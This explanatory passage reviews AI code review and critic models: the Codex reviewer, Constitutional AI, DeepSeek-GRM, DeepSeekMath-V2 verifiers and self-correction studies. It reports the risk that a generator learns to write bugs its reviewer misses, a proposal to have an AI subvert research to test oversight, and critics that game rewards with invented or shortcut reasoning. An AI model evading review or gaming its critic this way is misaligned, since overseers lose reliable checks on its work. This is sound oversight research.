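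The seven-point gap has several possible explanations. The reviewer may make more mistakes about model-written code. People may also care less about code that an agent produced in a few minutes, and discard it instead of fixing it. Zhong and colleagues found a gap in the opposite direction, with related changes directly following 30.9% of AI comments on AI-written code and 24.5% of those on human-written code. In 94% of the AI-on-AI conversations, an agent was reviewing its own work. There were only 928 of these conversations. An agent may also be more willing than a person to apply whatever the reviewer proposes.

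A controlled test suggests that checking code is easier than writing it and can take less computation. Trębacz and colleagues collected problems that an earlier reviewer had found in OpenAI's own code and that people had confirmed, then measured how many GPT-5.1-Codex could find with different amounts of computation. Even with a small fraction of the tokens that the generator had used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. A larger budget mainly reduced false alarms and improved the reviewer's estimates of whether it was right.

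On Codex-written code, however, the reviewer found a smaller share of the known problems at every budget, and its recall fell faster as the budget shrank. There was therefore less room to reduce the budget on this code, which most needs oversight as agents write more of it.

The test contains only problems that an earlier reviewer found and a person confirmed, so it cannot measure how often the model misses flaws that both of them overlooked. If the model tends to miss the same kinds of flaws as the earlier reviewer, the test set will contain few examples of them.

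Deliberate or learned evasion would be harder still to detect. Trębacz and colleagues write that no clean direct measurement exists, so they watch how often the reviewer raises useful problems in each kind of code. A hypothetical example shows the weakness of relying on code authors' responses. Suppose the reviewer comments on 50 of 100 serious bugs and authors fix 25 of those 50. Later the generator learns to write bugs that the reviewer tends to overlook, so the reviewer comments on only 20 of 100 and authors fix 10. Authors have acted on half of the comments both times, even though the reviewer now misses 80 bugs instead of 50. The number of comments has fallen, but it would also fall if the generator wrote better code.

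To tell these cases apart, evaluators have to plant a known number of flaws. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal of this kind by Chan and colleagues, that companies direct an AI system to subvert their research and see whether their actual oversight would catch it. For code review, the planted flaws would have to come from the current generator rather than from people, because the test is whether the reviewer recognizes the flaws that model produces.

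### Relying on a clean review

Automatic comments add protection only if people keep looking for problems themselves. Trębacz said OpenAI had already started to see people rely on the automatic reviewer and assume code was safe to deploy if the reviewer raised no objections. This was not yet a prominent issue by the company's measure of how often problems slip through.

Suppose 100 pull requests contain 10 serious bugs. A careful engineer working alone would catch six and miss four. An automatic reviewer would catch five and miss five. If the engineer stays equally careful and the two miss bugs independently, two bugs get through. But if the engineer approves everything the reviewer passes, five get through, one more than when the engineer worked alone. Laboratory studies have found similar deference to AI advice, and a busy engineer has the additional reason that deferring saves time.

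Both companies therefore leave approval to people. Srikanth calls the Codex reviewer an additional reviewer and says that tests and required approvals still provide hard enforcement. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's tool does not approve pull requests either. It also reports that the share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the tool, which could be a sign of better oversight. If few of those pull requests received careful human review before, the tool added review that had been missing and did not merely replace human attention.

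The pressure on human reviewers is growing. According to Srikanth, the number of pull requests at OpenAI more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and July 2026. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites earlier studies in which most AI-written pull requests received no review. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that in one group of open-source projects that gradually adopted AI review, agents took part in reviewing 36% of pull requests on average.

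Bodkin and colleagues measured human attention in more than 2,000 open-source AI repositories by counting the comments people wrote per thousand lines of code in the pull requests they reviewed. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the rate fell by 54% for pull requests with no sign of AI use. For those with signs of AI use, the rate ended 64% below the same 2024 baseline. The median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code at the end of the period as at the start, so reviewers may have been writing a similar number of comments on many more lines.

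The share of pull requests that received a formal human review changed much less, staying near 80% among those with no sign of AI use. A company that tracked only whether someone had approved each change could easily miss the decline in comments. The study does not show that automatic reviewers caused this decline. People may have commented less partly because the code had fewer obvious faults by the time they saw it.

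Some OpenAI researchers describe a more complete change. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam as saying that he barely looks at raw code anymore and thinks human researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of work done by models. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, wrote that people were still reading the code perhaps one model generation earlier, but that there is now no real choice but to have a second copy of the model read the first one's output.

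## Critiques read by models instead of people

The Codex reviewer writes critiques for engineers, but models can also use critiques directly. A model may use a critique to revise an answer, or write one before giving a score that is used to train a generator. This saves people the work of reading each critique, but it also means that nobody is there to reject a false one.

### Revising an answer with a critique

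Saunders and colleagues tried this in 2022 with the model that had helped their labelers. The model revised its own summaries, receiving the summary and a critique for a conditional refinement but only the summary for a direct refinement. It kept the original whenever it rated the revision more likely to be flawed.

Large models improved their summaries both by refining them directly and by using critiques to refine them, while small models gained almost nothing from either method. Critiques seemed to beat direct refinement only when the model wrote several and used the one it rated most helpful.

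Writing several critiques takes extra computation, so a fair comparison must give other methods the same amount. Choosing the best of eight new summaries worked about as well as revising with the best critique. Choosing the best of eight revisions made without a critique seemed to work better than either, though the results were noisy.

This doesn't count against critiques for labelers, who need the flaw pointed out. A model that can recognize the better of two versions may not need the flaw described.

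### Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic used critiques and revisions to make training data. They wanted an assistant that would turn down harmful requests and explain why, without any human labels about harm. In place of labels they wrote a "constitution" of 16 principles for critiques and revisions, and another 16 for choosing between answers. The method has seven steps:

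1. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt meant to draw out harmful behavior. Asked for help getting into a neighbor's wifi, it recommends an app.
2. The program draws a principle at random and asks the model how its answer is harmful. The model writes that breaking into the network invades the neighbor's privacy and may be illegal.
3. The model rewrites the answer, now advising against the idea.
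4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has four revisions.
5. The researchers train a new model on the revisions, along with helpful answers to ordinary requests.
6. The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a judging model picks the less harmful one according to a random principle. The probabilities it gives to the two options become the label.
7. A reward model learns from these labels and from human comparisons of helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

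Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant significantly less harmful than one trained on human labels about harm. But with too much training, it became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "valid, valued, and cared for" to its responses.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether step 2 was necessary. For small models, revisions written after a critique were less harmful than direct revisions, according to a reward model trained on human feedback. For large models there was no noticeable difference. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. The instruction to remove harmful content probably accounts for most of the improvement.

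The researchers kept the critiques partly because critiques might make the model's reasoning more transparent. It is doubtful that they do, since a revision can be good even when the critique behind it is wrong.

People still had plenty of influence. They wrote 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts, as well as the principles, which the researchers admit they chose in a fairly ad hoc way. They also supplied all 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, and the model in step 1 had learned from human feedback. But nobody judged individual training answers for harm, so if the judging model misread a principle, it could repeat the mistake in thousands of labels.

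### Critics that assign the training score

An ordinary reward model scores an answer without giving reasons. A generative reward model first writes an evaluation, then derives the score from it. Papers on these models call the whole evaluation a critique, even when it includes praise.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe one such model, DeepSeek-GRM, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. Given a question and several answers, it writes principles that suit the question, critiques the answers against them, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. In the main stage of training, it receives a reward of 1 if it gives the highest score to the answer known from existing datasets to be best, and −1 otherwise.

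The model writes somewhat different principles each time, so the researchers had it evaluate the same answers 32 times and added up the scores. They also trained a meta reward model to predict which evaluations were correct, and counted only the 16 it rated highest. The table compares these methods with an ordinary reward model built on the same base model.

| Grader | Average over four sets of tests | Set with objectively correct answers |
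|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one evaluation | 69.9% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 evaluations | 71.0% | 60.4% |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best 16 of 32 | 72.8% | 63.2% |

Written evaluations did better on average, but the ordinary reward model still did better on questions with objectively right or wrong answers. Liu and colleagues did not use the critic to train a generator, leaving that for future work.

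The Chinese company Moonshot AI did use a critic in this way. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), its model K2 writes several answers to an open-ended request, then acts as the critic and compares them in pairs against rubrics, or lists of criteria. Some rubrics cover clarity and relevance, while others rule out tricks that might win undeserved reward, such as opening with praise for the user or explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot's staff write further rubrics for particular kinds of request. The reward comes from the critic's ranking.

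K2 first learns to judge from preference datasets. During reinforcement learning, the critic also keeps training on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Moonshot expects this to improve its judgment of essays and advice too. The report credits the method with broad improvements, including in creative writing, but offers no comparison with a critic that lacked this extra training.

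The report acknowledges that K2 may sound certain when it should not, because the rubrics penalize hedging and reward direct answers. More training on mathematics probably wouldn't fix this, because a program that checks solutions doesn't assess their tone.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Training rewards DeepSeek-GRM only for its scores, so a false critique carries no penalty if the best answer still gets the highest score. When Liu and colleagues told the model in advance which answer was best, it sometimes took shortcuts in the critique, especially on reasoning tasks.

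In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how far a critic's verdicts can diverge from its reasons. Their critic lists criteria for comparing two answers, decides which answer is better on each, and chooses an overall winner. They started with a critic trained to imitate a larger model's evaluations and continued its training with different rewards. They then compared its judgments with references that another model had compiled from detailed human feedback.

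| Training | Correct overall choice | Correct judgments on single criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.75% | 58.62% |
| Then reward for the overall choice | 74.93% | 54.28% |
| Then reward for the choice and each judgment, with guidance on criteria | 76.68% | 65.75% |

Rewarding critics only for their overall choice improved their verdicts but made their reasons worse. A critic can choose an answer for its length or style and then claim that it is better on every criterion.

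To prevent this, Chen and colleagues trained a separate model to judge one criterion at a time. This model isn't given the critic's overall choice, so its judgments can't simply follow that choice. The critic is rewarded for each judgment that matches the separate model's. Generators trained on the improved critic's choices also did better on two tests of general chat ability. But the separate model was trained on the larger model's evaluations, so the two could make the same mistakes.

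### A verifier checked for invented flaws

DeepSeek ran into the same weakness with mathematical proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) note that rewarding correct final answers does not suit proofs, which may have no numerical answer to check. They trained a verifier to read a proof written in ordinary mathematical language, list its problems and score it. The verifier gives 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors, and 0 to a fundamentally flawed one.

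Mathematical experts scored a sample of model-written proofs. The verifier's reward was:

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

A verifier that correctly scored a bad proof 0 earned full reward even if it had invented the flaw it described. The researchers therefore had experts score the verifier's analyses, and trained a meta-verifier to predict those scores by checking whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the verdict. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct verdict based on an invented flaw could earn nothing.

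The meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's own scores for proofs were as accurate as before. The true improvement may be smaller, because the verifier was trained to raise the meta-verifier's scores.

The verifier then trained a generator, which had to write a proof and an honest analysis of it. Leaving out a check on the format, the reward was:

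0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its analysis

The generator has a small incentive to admit a flaw in its proof and a much larger one to fix it. If the quality of the analysis is 1, a complete proof that the generator correctly rates as complete receives a reward of 1. A fatally flawed proof receives 0.24 if the generator admits the flaw and 0 if it claims the proof is complete.

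For the hardest problems, the system kept 64 candidate proofs and had the model analyze each one 64 times. It used the analyses, especially those that reported problems, to write new versions of the proofs, and repeated this process for up to 16 rounds. Experts then graded the best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

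Repeated checking works well against flaws that the verifier sometimes detects, but it doesn't help with flaws the verifier can't detect at all. If the verifier detects a flaw 10% of the time and each check is independent, the flaw survives 64 checks about 0.1% of the time.

### Critics of critics and the 2018 proposal

*DeepSeekMath-V2* has a proof generator, a critic of the proofs and a critic of those critiques. This looks like recursive reward modeling, but people have a different role.

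| What needs judging | Role of experts at first | Procedure in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs | Scored a sample | The verifier analyzes each new proof many times |
| The verifier's analyses | Scored a sample | A majority of the meta-verifier's assessments decides whether each reported problem is valid |
| The meta-verifier's assessments | Supplied the scores it had to match | No further check |

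As the proofs became harder to grade, Shao and colleagues showed experts several of the verifier's analyses to point out possible problems, an approach close to the 2018 idea. This is a documented case of a company using AI critiques to help people label training data, though the paper does not measure how much the critiques helped.

The researchers then noticed that the experts were mostly checking whether the reported problems were real, which was the meta-verifier's job, so they automated this check too. A proof received the lowest score that any analysis gave it if enough of the analyses giving that score passed the meta-verifier's check. If no analysis found a valid problem, the proof received a 1. The procedure could send unclear cases to experts or discard them. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced all human labels.

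In the 2018 proposal, by contrast, a person still gives the feedback at every level, with help from assistants. DeepSeek's experts wrote the scoring rules, supplied the early scores and checked the quality of the automatic labels, which the paper says agreed well with expert judgment. But if every analysis misses a flaw, the proof gets a perfect label, and training on that label teaches the next verifier to miss it too.

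The meta-verifier also has the weakness it was built to fix. Its reward depends on its score and format, so it could reach the right score for an invented reason. This matters less at the top level because the system uses only the score, but the system still relies on a critic that has to be trusted.

Experts could still grade the finished proofs. The project therefore shows that a few levels of critics can save a lot of expert labor, but not that they work when no expert can check the result.

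### Can a model correct itself?

The main objection to this is that a model with no new information may be unable to tell whether its answer was wrong. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, where they asked models to answer a question, review the answer for problems, and answer again.

Accuracy usually fell. After two rounds, GPT-4 dropped from 95.5% to 89.0% on grade-school math, and Llama-2 from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5 dropped from 75.8% to 41.8% on multiple-choice common-sense questions, often replacing a correct answer with a wrong one that sounded relevant.

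Earlier studies had reported large gains because they used the answer key to decide when to stop. The model revised only wrong answers, so it could never spoil a right one. With that help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. Blind guessing would have done nearly as well. Each question has five options, so two new guesses among the remaining four would fix half the errors and bring the score to 87.9%.

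Huang and colleagues also compared methods that used the same number of model responses. On mathematics problems, copies of a model that criticized one another's answers reached 83.0% accuracy with nine responses, while a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%.

In another experiment, they found that a reported gain on a writing task came from instructions that appeared only in the request for feedback. Putting those instructions in the original request worked better. Constitutional AI is less exposed to this criticism because its purpose is to train the extra instructions into the model.

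Newer models do better. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested several on logic puzzles, difficult exam questions and word games. Revision improved the models' combined results on every test. The change in accuracy is the share of all questions where a wrong answer became right, minus the share where a right one became wrong.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
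|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, logical formulas | 34.6% | 65.0% | 32.5% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logical formulas | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, expert-level questions | 13.5% | 20.0% | 15.0% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.75% | 13.25% |

The models improved most on logical formulas. Proposed values for a formula are easy to check, which may be why the models rarely replaced a correct answer there. On the other question sets, models changed up to 13.25% of the answers from correct to incorrect. The strongest models improved less on most tests, perhaps because they had already checked their work before answering.

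Not all of these gains came from critiques. For the formulas, the model looked at its answer again without writing a separate critique. Stav and colleagues also did not compare revision with a vote among fresh attempts. *Reward Engine* (2026) cites work by Stechly and colleagues showing that asking a model to try again can account for improvements credited to critiques.

Models can also learn to correct themselves. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) lists two methods, SCoRe and S²R, that train this skill with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also trained its proof generator to correct itself. Before this training, the generator tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Afterward, it could pick out its better proofs and improve them over several revisions. The outside information behind this improvement came earlier, from the experts'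 scores.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a critique is not outside evidence merely because a separate model call produced it. A critic that only rereads a program draws another inference from the same code, while one that runs the program, as the Codex reviewer can, may learn something new.

### Where tests and formal proofs run out

Training doesn't need a critic when tests can grade a program or a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step of a formal proof. Moonshot trained K2 on many tasks of this kind, with software that could run more than 10,000 isolated test environments at once. People still have to make sure that the formal statement or the tests capture what they wanted.

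Developers can also use automatic checks to train a critic for tasks that lack such checks. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a critic that reads the record of a coding agent's work and predicts whether the result is correct. The critic receives a reward of 1 if its verdict agrees with the tests and −1 if not. But this reward depends only on the verdict, and *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which concerns critics of images, warns that a model can do well on such a reward by guessing or following superficial patterns.

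Models have no tests to learn from in tasks like writing and giving advice. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) rewards a critique if it identifies a real weakness, the generator acts on it, and the answer improves in that respect. This favors useful critiques over those that only sound plausible, but another model judges whether all three conditions hold.

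*EnGRICH* (2026) reintroduces human input by training a critic with critiques that people wrote. A fixed model compares the critic's evaluation with a list of specific points, such as that one answer's multiplication is wrong, and marks each point as covered, missing or contradicted. The training also includes 48,000 pairs of answers with only a preference label, so human critiques guide only part of it.
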